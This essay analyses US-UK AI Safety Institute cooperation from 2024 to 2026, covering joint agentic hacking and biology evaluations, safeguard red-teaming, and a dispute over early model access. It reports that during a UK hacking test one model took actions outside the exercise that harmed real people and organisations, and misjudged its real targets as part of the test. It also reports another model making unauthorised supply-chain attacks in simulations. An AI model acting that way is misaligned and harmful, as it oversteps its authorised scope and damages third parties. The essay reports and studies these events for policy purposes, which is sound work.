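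When Britain launched its institute, it announced partnerships with both the US institute and the government of Singapore, which had no equivalent of the Atlantic Declaration. This suggests that Britain did not need a leaders' declaration to find partners for AI testing. But Singapore's minister, Josephine Teo, linked the new partnership to two memorandums that Britain and Singapore had signed earlier that year, on emerging technologies and on data, so an earlier non-binding agreement can evidently make the next one easier. In the same announcement, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Raimondo promised that the institutes would work "in lockstep" but did not mention the Declaration.

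The United States was also looking for partners beyond Britain. At the signing in April 2024, Raimondo said that she would leave for Belgium that Wednesday to continue work on AI in talks with the EU, and that she expected more partnerships "in the weeks and months ahead". Britain and the United States both had new institutes doing similar work, and the US government wanted a global network of them, so some agreement between the two institutes was likely by the end of 2024. Without the Declaration, it might have come somewhat later or with less ceremony. Raimondo's pledge at Bletchley led directly to the memorandum, and she might well have gone to Bletchley without the Declaration.

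## What the cooperation produced and whether it lasted

The two institutes published their first joint test in November 2024, about seven months after signing the memorandum. They had promised to test a model that was already public, but they tested one before its release. Their working relationship then survived new governments in both countries. Britain's early access to American models was less secure, and in September 2026 the White House asked companies to withhold it.

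### The joint tests of 2024

The first model was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes (AISIs) each ran their own tests, but they compared methods and helped interpret each other's findings (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They gave Anthropic their initial results before the release and published their technical report four weeks after it. The tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards against misuse.

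The hacking tests show how the work was done. The UK institute set the model 47 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a computer system to find a hidden string of text. It took 15 from a public competition and had experts write the other 32 privately, partly to make it less likely that the model had seen the answers in training. Reviewers rated each challenge by the skill it needed, from "technical non-expert" (a software engineer with little security knowledge, for example) through "apprentice" and "practitioner" to "expert".

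The model worked as an agent, taking a series of actions by itself. The evaluators' software sent it the task, a list of tools and a record of its steps so far. The model replied with reasoning and a command. The software ran the command on an isolated machine and added the result to the next prompt. The main score was the share of challenges the model solved at least once in ten attempts.

By that measure, the new Sonnet solved 90% of the 29 non-expert challenges, compared with 82% for the previous Sonnet and 52% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On the 14 apprentice challenges, the scores were 36%, 29% and 0%. The two Sonnets differed by only one apprentice challenge, which is weak evidence that the new model was better. None of the models solved the three challenges at practitioner level or above.

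Staff then looked at how much human help the model would need on tasks it had failed. On one of the harder tasks, it reliably found two of the three weaknesses, but even with extra hints it could not exploit the one that mattered most. On another, staff gave it the right strategy and part of the code, but it still failed to write a working attack.

The US institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from professional competitions, and gave the model ten attempts at each. The new Sonnet solved 32.5% of them at least once and the best comparison model solved 35%, again a difference of one challenge. No model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

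In biology, the US institute found the model slightly better than human experts at questions about DNA and protein sequences when it could use software tools, but much weaker on laboratory protocols. The UK institute did not publish its biology findings. On a test of improving machine-learning models, the new Sonnet averaged 57% and the best comparison model averaged 48%. A score of 0% meant no improvement, and 100% matched the best human result.

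The institutes warned against reading their results as a judgement on whether the model was safe to release. They had only a short time with it, and they expected users to find better techniques later. The tests gave the two governments and Anthropic information, but neither institute could have stopped the release.

The second joint report, on OpenAI's o1, came out in December 2024 and did not cover safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) found that o1 solved 45% of the Cybench challenges in the American tests, ten percentage points more than the best comparison model. On the British challenges, it did worse than the best comparison model at non-expert level (79% against 90%) and tied with it at apprentice level (46%). Someone who saw only the American results would have thought o1 a clear advance in hacking, which is a good argument for having two teams test the same model. The teams tested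 an early version that had trouble using tools, and staff had to build workarounds, so the finished model may have been more capable.

### Joint work in 2025 and 2026

The o1 report is the last joint pre-release evaluation in UK AISI's list of posts, which runs to late October 2026. The UK institute continued to evaluate new models on its own, including a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025.

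In 2025 the two institutes turned to finding weaknesses that companies could fix. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the UK institute began testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. The US institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Both institutes also tested the filters that Anthropic uses to block dangerous requests, and the law firm Burges Salmon reports that Anthropic changed its system's design as a result.

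CAISI (2025) describes this research as "completed in partnership" with the UK institute, but in OpenAI's case the two seem to have divided the work, with the Americans working on agents and the British on biology. The research may still have been more useful than the 2024 tests, because the companies changed their products in response.

The institutes resumed joint evaluations in July 2026 with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to release its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for download by 27 July. The institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

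The institutes measured how far Kimi K3 could get in turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. It never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the strongest models did so on about 20 of the 41. The institutes also had it attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. The model's safeguards did not prevent these attempts.

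The simulated network had no active defenders, and the institutes had switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. Even so, the result was useful to both governments, because anyone can download an open-weight model and its developer cannot withdraw it.

### Which promises the institutes kept

The memorandum made one countable promise, to carry out a joint test on a publicly accessible model, and the Kimi K3 test is the clearest match for it. The evidence on the other promises is more mixed.

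| Promise in the 2024 memorandum | Public record by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Shared approach to evaluations | Largely met: a common agent design, and American use of Inspect, the UK institute's testing software |
| At least one joint test on a public model | Met, with two pre-release tests as well |
| Joint technical research | Partly met, through the 2025 work on safeguards |
| Possible staff exchanges | No clear record |
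| Wide sharing of information | Some sharing for the joint reports, but the extent is not public |
| Similar partnerships with other countries | Met on the British side, with Canada, Australia and Germany among the partners |

The Declaration's own project on privacy-enhancing technologies did much worse, with no visible progress by June 2024. The only joint work Lentini and colleagues identified was a set of prize challenges from 2022, the year before the Declaration.

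### The BritishAmerican Business scorecard

In their two reviews for BritishAmerican Business, Lentini and colleagues rated each of the sixteen commitments green, amber or red.

| Edition | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| June 2024 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Part of the improvement comes from a change in the definition of green. In the first edition, green meant that the governments had met a commitment. In the second, Lentini and colleagues also gave green to some commitments that were not fully met but on which the governments had made substantial progress over the year. The first edition was lenient in a different way, because amber included commitments that it was too early to judge.

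The AI item itself was the Bletchley summit and American attendance at it. It was almost certainly one of the three items rated green in December 2023, because the summit had already taken place and came first among the areas of progress in the review. The green results in June 2024 included "additional collaboration in AI". A green rating for the summit does not show whether AI became safer.

BritishAmerican Business was more pessimistic in its June 2024 press release than in the review itself, warning that the Declaration was at risk of becoming a missed opportunity. The government changed in Britain in July 2024 and in the United States in January 2025.

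### New governments and new names

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own institute in June. The American change was larger because the new name, Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), includes neither "safety" nor "security". President Donald Trump's AI Action Plan assigned CAISI to work with American developers to protect companies from security risks such as hacking.

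The change of emphasis probably helped the partnership survive. Hacking and biological weapons had been central to the joint tests since 2024, so the institutes could present the same work as security research. The joint projects of 2025 and 2026 all took place under Trump.

The two governments also signed the Technology Prosperity Deal during Trump's state visit to Britain in September 2025. *The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal* (Lentini and Adam, 2025) describes it as a memorandum of understanding on fast-growing technologies such as AI, quantum computing and nuclear power. According to the text quoted in Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption*, its AI terms cover "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", computing infrastructure, scientific data and exports of chips, data centres and models. The governments also plan to use their expertise in measurement and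 evaluations "to enable adoption and advance our collective security".

The Declaration had paired AI's opportunities with its risks, but in the 2025 deal evaluation is mainly a way to get more people to use AI. Sarah Cameron, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, noticed a similar gap between the deal and Britain's AI plan, which says that innovation must come with effective assurance and protection for citizens. According to press reports, the US paused work on the deal in December 2025 over trade disagreements.

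### The dispute over early access

The trouble over testing began with an accident in July 2026. During a hacking evaluation at the UK institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its normal practice. On 4 August it published a report, and it has since changed the practice.

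A month later Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, without giving it to the UK institute first. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported on 9 September that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Jones (2026) reported the same that day in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Anthropic had announced that only certain American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to widen access to partners in the US and abroad.

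On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the president. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

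A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. This concern is reasonable, because a model that is good at finding security flaws is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed theirs, and each extra organisation with early access adds some risk of a leak. The stated reason was unrelated to the accident in July, though the accident is unlikely to have helped Britain's case.

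The official also said that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 tests, when both institutes worked on the models during the same period before release, or with the fact that Anthropic first excluded the UK institute only that month. The policy may have been recent, or officials may have applied it without telling anyone.

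The British side said less in public. Henry de Zoete, the UK institute's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's model. The case for British access rests largely on what the institute has found when given access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests. Without those tests, a developer loses a free and well-funded check on its product.

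On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the decision. Companies could again give Britain early access without going against the White House, according to the Reuters story *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* in The Straits Times (2026). Reuters interpreted the reversal as part of a softer American approach to international AI safety, and noted that Trump's AI task force had said two days earlier that developers must report security incidents. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions.

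Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. For Mythos 5.1 the gap was at least a month, since Anthropic had already withheld the model by 9 September. The Telegraph also reported only permission to share, which does not oblige a company to do so.

The evidence of access since then is encouraging but indirect. Even during the dispute, on 28 September, the UK institute published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The evaluation found that in simulations the model made unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The institute could have tested a version that was already available, so the evaluation does not prove that it had early access.

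On 23 October Anthropic and the institute published parallel investigations of the July accident. The institute's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated rerun of the evaluation, in which Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. The two organisations were clearly still working together, though on a model that the institute already had.

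### Resilience or dependence

The White House request did not break the memorandum's published terms, which promise a joint test only on a publicly accessible model. The UK institute's one-line summary of the agreement adds that the two institutes would "share model access". If the unpublished text contains such a promise, the request arguably went against its spirit. But the memorandum is not binding, and critics had warned in 2023 that nobody could enforce promises of this kind.

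Pre-release testing depends on the companies' consent. OpenAI calls its agreements with both institutes voluntary, and *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits UK AISI's results to the "in-depth model access" the companies provided. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model and that changing this would take legislation.

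Considerable evidence supports the view that informal ties are resilient. After Sunak's summit, the institutes kept working together under three British prime ministers (Sunak, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham) and through a change of party in Washington. They published the Kimi K3 test only two months before the dispute. The White House changed its position within weeks, and officials could resume the old arrangement without renegotiating a treaty.

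The case for dependence is stronger on early access. Anthropic appears to have complied with a request that, as far as anyone has reported, had no legal force. Earlier in 2026, the same administration had blocked the company from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, so a refusal could have hurt the company. Washington also ended the dispute. British lobbying may have helped, but there is no public evidence that it did, or that anyone in the White House gave weight to the memorandum or the Declaration.

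The two views are mostly about different things. Cooperation between the institutes has proved fairly durable because both governments gain from it and it requires little of them. British access to unreleased American models depends on the US government, which can interrupt it at short notice and did so the first time it saw a security reason to.

Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. A British law could require companies to submit models for testing instead of relying on their goodwill. It would not remove the American veto, because a company facing a British order and a White House request could keep its model out of Britain.

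Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to depend less on early access. They suggest that it help build a British industry of independent AI testers and take on neglected research, such as ways to identify and trace AI agents. They also think it could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. This is sensible advice, but early access remains hard to replace. On 30 November Burnham read MPs part of a letter in which the institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, with evidence that this was speeding up development (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). That kind of risk is difficult to judge from released products alone. The institute also could not have waited for the release of Mythos 5.1 to test it, because Anthropic at first offered the model only to American organisations.
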